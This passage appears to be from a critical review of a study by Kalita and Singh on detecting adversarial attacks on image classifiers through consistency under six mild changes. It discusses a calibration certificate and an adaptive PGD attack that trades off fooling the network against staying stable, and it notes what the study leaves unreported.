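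Kalita and Singh also turn the inequality into a certificate. They use unlabelled calibration pictures to find a margin above which the six mild changes are very unlikely to flip the classifier's answer, and they certify any new picture whose margin exceeds it. With an allowed failure rate of 5 per cent, they certified 23 per cent of pictures on average, and none of their 84 runs exceeded the allowed rate. The certificate does not protect against an attacker, because the calibration pictures contain no attacks and the only test is whether the margin is large. An attack with a high kappa could easily pass it.

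The PGD results above come from an attacker who ignores the detector. In a further test on four networks, Kalita and Singh added a term to the attack that rewards answers for staying stable under the six changes. At a budget of 8/255 they found:

| Weight on stability | Attacks that change the label | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

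They conclude that, with this attack, the attacker can either fool the network or stay stable, but can rarely do both. The last row supports this. More than nine in ten of its attacked pictures kept their original label, so the low AUROC mostly reflects failed attacks that happened to be very stable, and is less bad for the defender than it looks. The middle row is more worrying, because the attacker still changed the label on 86 per cent of pictures while the detector lost over a third of its advantage over chance.

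An operator would need to know how many attacked pictures are both misclassified and accepted when the detector rejects, say, 1 per cent of clean ones. Stutz and colleagues measured almost exactly this, but Kalita and Singh report only AUROCs and success rates. Kalita and Singh's informed attack used only 20 steps and one form of objective, and they make no claim of adversarial robustness. Stutz and colleagues needed up to 1,000 iterations and many restarts when attacking their own defence, and still missed errors that Chen and colleagues later found.
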